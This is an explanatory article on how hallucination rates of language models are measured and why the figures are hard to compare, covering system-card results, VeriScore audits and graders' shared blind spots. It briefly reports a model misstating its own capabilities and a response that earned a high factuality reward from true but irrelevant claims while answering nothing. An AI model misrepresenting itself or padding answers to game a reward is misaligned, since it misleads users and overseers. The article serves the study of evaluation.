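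| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

gpt-5-thinking made almost as many correct claims as o3 (last column), so it didn't lower its error rate just by saying less. The first two columns count different things, since the second leaves out responses with only minor errors. By these figures, gpt-5-thinking made roughly one wrong claim for every three responses, so up to a third of its responses may have contained an error of some kind.

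OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. Staff then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. This is plausible, since the students in the *DeepFact* study also missed errors and the DeepResearchEval review often sided with the agent. But the people judged only extracted claims, so the comparison doesn't measure how many errors were in claims the grader never extracted.

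It is also unclear which claims the human reviewers checked. The grader found errors in less than 13% of each model's claims. If the reviewers checked a random sample and disagreed with the grader on 25% of it, at least 12% of the sample would be claims that they rejected and the grader accepted. OpenAI's explanation that the grader catches errors people miss would fit the disagreement better if the sample contained an unusually large share of claims the grader had flagged.

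As with FActScore, the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute rates because one grader judged them all. If a grader wrongly flagged 3% of true claims, those mistakes alone would account for about two-thirds of gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% rate.

OpenAI ran another test on public prompts from LongFact and FActScore. o3 listed the relevant claims in each response, then used a browser to label them, in batches of ten, as true, false or unsure. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. o3 also graded its own responses, so any bias in its own favour would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

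The choice of prompts greatly affects the error rate. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 40% for gpt-5-thinking without web access. The same model made errors in 4.5% of its claims in the conversation test, where it could browse and the prompts were closer to everyday use.

### Tests of later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) used three sets of harder prompts: one representing conversations that call for many facts, one of conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grader with web access again looked for errors, but the response-level measure now counted any factual error, not just major ones.

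GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that the underlying rates don't represent everyday use, because it selected prompts on which models are especially likely to hallucinate. The reductions are also relative, so 60% could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 50% to 20%.

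Conversations flagged by users can also favour newer models, since they were by definition difficult for older ones. If this effect were large, Sol should have improved most on that set, but it improved about equally on all three sets.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results only for conversations in which users had flagged an error. It measures whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Repeated errors are easier to grade because the user has already pointed out the false claim, but checking for them can't reveal new errors. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

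OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. These probably measure something different from the similar figures for gpt-5-thinking and o3 (4.5% and 12.7%). The table of results puts the benchmark under alignment, and elsewhere in the announcement OpenAI describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio between the two scores.

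These numbers also changed during the launch. Forlini reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version and test setup. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said the system card gave barely any details about this benchmark, not even the number of test items.

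Comparisons across system cards are risky even when the measure has the same name. According to the news site Aigazine, the card for GPT-5.2 put GPT-5 Thinking's claim error rate at 1.1%, down from the original 4.5%, and its share of responses with a major error at 7.3%, up from 4.8%. Because the two rates moved in opposite directions, OpenAI must have changed at least one of the prompts, the grader and the definitions.

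*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's published results on several tests that already have an answer key. The model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified. On a multilingual test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it was wrong on 12.1% of questions and answered "unsure" on 55.2%. These tests don't show whether the model introduces errors while writing an article.

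### How much a score depends on the method

Academic researchers often use VeriScore to measure whether a training method has made a model more accurate. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with five such methods and scored them all the same way. None substantially improved the model. One of the methods was Chen and colleagues' reward for precision, detail and relevance. Amatya and colleagues had the resources for only about a tenth of the training that Chen's team used, so their result doesn't refute the gains Chen's team published.

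Two of the study's researchers independently labelled 300 claims using the search results VeriScore had retrieved. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled for web support. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

VeriScore therefore tends to underrate models. It gave the untrained model's biographies an average precision of 35%. If the audit's rates held for all those claims, the search results would actually support about 57% of them. The share that is factually correct could be higher still, because the annotators also counted a claim as unsupported when the search had found no useful evidence. VeriScore was also too strict in the *DeepFact* test, where it accepted only 37% of the supported sentences.

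Other choices changed scores more than any of the training methods did, according to Amatya and colleagues:

| Change in the measurement | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Use the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search | The untrained model's precision on biographies falls from 35% to 14% |
| Stop giving credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the request | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general instructions |
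| Raise K, the target number of supported claims in F1@K, from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 44% to 33% |
| Leave out responses with no claims instead of scoring them 0 | The precision of one model that gives very short answers rises from 10% to 78% |
| Use a different model to grade short answers | Up to a third of the labels change on one set of questions |

Wikipedia also changed the ranking, moving two of the trained models from below the untrained one to above it. Scores can vary even with the same method. When VeriScore was run twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

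Excluding irrelevant claims lowers precision partly because the filter also removes relevant ones. When the annotators agreed on relevance, they judged only 55% of the claims it removed to be irrelevant. But irrelevant claims can inflate a factuality score. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one model responded that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. The response contained nothing about him, but it earned a factuality reward of 0.93 out of 1 because most of its claims were true.

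### Blind spots that graders share with models

A grader can't correct a chatbot's error if it makes the same error itself. Models from one developer may learn the same falsehoods from similar training text, and web access corrects only some of them. If a chatbot and its grader both find a NASA page with an outdated count of Jupiter's moons, the grader may confirm the chatbot's error. A grader from another developer might have learned different falsehoods, but it could still find the same page.

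Adding auditors doesn't necessarily help. Huang and colleagues had AI agents audit one another and found that a strong agent auditing a weak one did about as well as a weak agent auditing a strong one. They concluded that the evidence the two agents had found limited the results, not the auditor's judgement. If graders search in similar ways, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

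Planted errors can reveal shared blind spots, because the person who planted the error knows the answer without asking a model. Someone could insert "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn" into an accurate article and count how many graders notice it. Obeso and colleagues similarly put errors into Wikipedia passages to test their labelling method. But planted errors include only the mistakes people think of, and they may be easier or harder to catch than the ones models make on their own.

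### What outsiders can repeat

OpenAI's conversation prompts represent everyday requests better than biographies do. OpenAI has good reasons to keep them private, since they come from users and a model can't learn the answers to a test that isn't public. But outsiders can't see how hard the prompts are, check the grader's verdicts or try a different grader, so they can't verify the error rates.

The tests on LongFact and FActScore are easier to repeat because OpenAI published the instructions it gave o3. Someone with access to the models could rerun the tests, or use another company's grader to see whether the ranking changes. The numbers would probably differ, since web pages change and companies retire models. Amatya and colleagues had to replace a judge that was no longer available. They also used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026 instead of 2024, which shifted the scores of unchanged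 models by about 19 points.

Huang and colleagues released their benchmark with the reasons behind each label, so outsiders can challenge individual labels and not just the overall score. Because the labels can change, the team asks researchers to state which version they used. After OpenAI revised Astra's results, Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, similarly told Forlini that companies should report what has changed about a test whenever they revise a score.
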